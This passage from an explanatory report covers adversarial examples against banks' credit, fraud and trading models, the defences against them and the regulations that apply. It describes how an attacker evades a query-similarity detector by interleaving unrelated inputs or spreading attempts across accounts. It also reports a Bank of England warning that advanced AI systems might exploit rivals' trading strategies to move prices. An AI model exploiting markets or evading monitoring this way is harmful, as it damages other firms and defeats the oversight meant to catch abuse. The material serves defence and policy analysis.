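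| Model validation | Specialists test the model before and during use | A feasible change alters the decision | Weaknesses that ordinary test data do not reveal |

Circuit breakers are meant for extreme moves. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and tighter limits apply to individual shares. The fall after the 2013 tweet was far too small to trigger the market-wide pause. The 2010 fall did not trigger the market-wide limits then in force either. But a five-second pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

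Surveillance can be slow. Authorities arrested Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. But even when surveillance is too late to prevent a loss, it can still deter spoofers through the risk of prison.

Manual review can catch errors only in the cases staff see, and at the Luxembourg bank they saw only refused requests. Checking a random sample of approvals would give staff a chance to catch some requests that were wrongly approved.

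Identity checks make repeated attempts harder, because an attacker who has used up one identity needs another. However, many of these checks now rely on learned models, as did the one in the Chinese tax fraud.

A bank can also watch for repeated attempts. Eykholt and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that an attacker could query but not inspect. Without monitoring, the attack always succeeded, after 63 queries on average. They then added a detector that stored the last 50 inputs and raised an alarm when a new one was very similar. It detected the attack in 76 of 100 trials, but an attacker who submitted enough unrelated images between attempts succeeded almost every time. An attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts, so a bank would have to compare payments made with different cards. It would also have to avoid flagging honest customers who retry a declined payment.

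Firms can also hide the model's output. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers that combine learned models with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries, and few messages reach the deep networks in the last layer. The filter also delays its response, which depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer caught the message.

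### Rules and official views

The European Union's AI Act and the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, mention adversarial examples by name, but the current US guidance on banks' models does not.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model make a mistake ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). The article sets no perturbation limit or minimum robust accuracy.

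The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Its list of high-risk uses does not include trading models. Article 15 therefore covers only credit scoring among the three kinds of financial model discussed here. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027.

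In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 framework. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, such as a boosted-tree credit model, but not generative or agentic AI, such as a language-model agent that trades on the news. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information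 about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

The guidance does not mention adversarial examples, but some of its recommendations could help to find them. It advises banks to have independent experts challenge a model, to test it on data from other periods, and to compare its predictions with later outcomes. The expert challenge could include an attack by an informed tester. The other two checks mainly measure clean accuracy, not robust accuracy. When a lender compares predictions with outcomes, an attack might eventually show up as an unexplained rise in defaults among approved applicants, but only after the lender has lost money.

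The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider whether several models share data, assumptions or methods, because they could then fail together. These similarities can also help an adversarial example transfer from one model to another. A bank that buys a model from an outside supplier may not receive the code or training data, and so may be unable to run a white-box test.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy gives organisations a common vocabulary. It classifies adversarial examples under evasion, separately from poisoning and privacy attacks, and describes white-box, black-box and transfer attacks along with the limits of known defences. Its use is voluntary, and because it is written for every industry, it does not estimate how likely an attack on a bank is.

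Bodies that oversee the whole financial system have concentrated on wider risks. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, highlighted four: dependence on a few suppliers, models that make markets move together, cyberattacks, and weaknesses in models, data and governance. Adversarial examples could fall under cyberattacks or model weaknesses but are not listed separately.

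The Bank of England comes closest to describing an attack on a trading model. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced AI systems might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies, and so trigger or amplify price movements. Such a system could use adversarial examples, but it could also use ordinary spoofing or trade ahead of a predictable rival. The committee presented this as a possible future risk and did not claim that it had happened.
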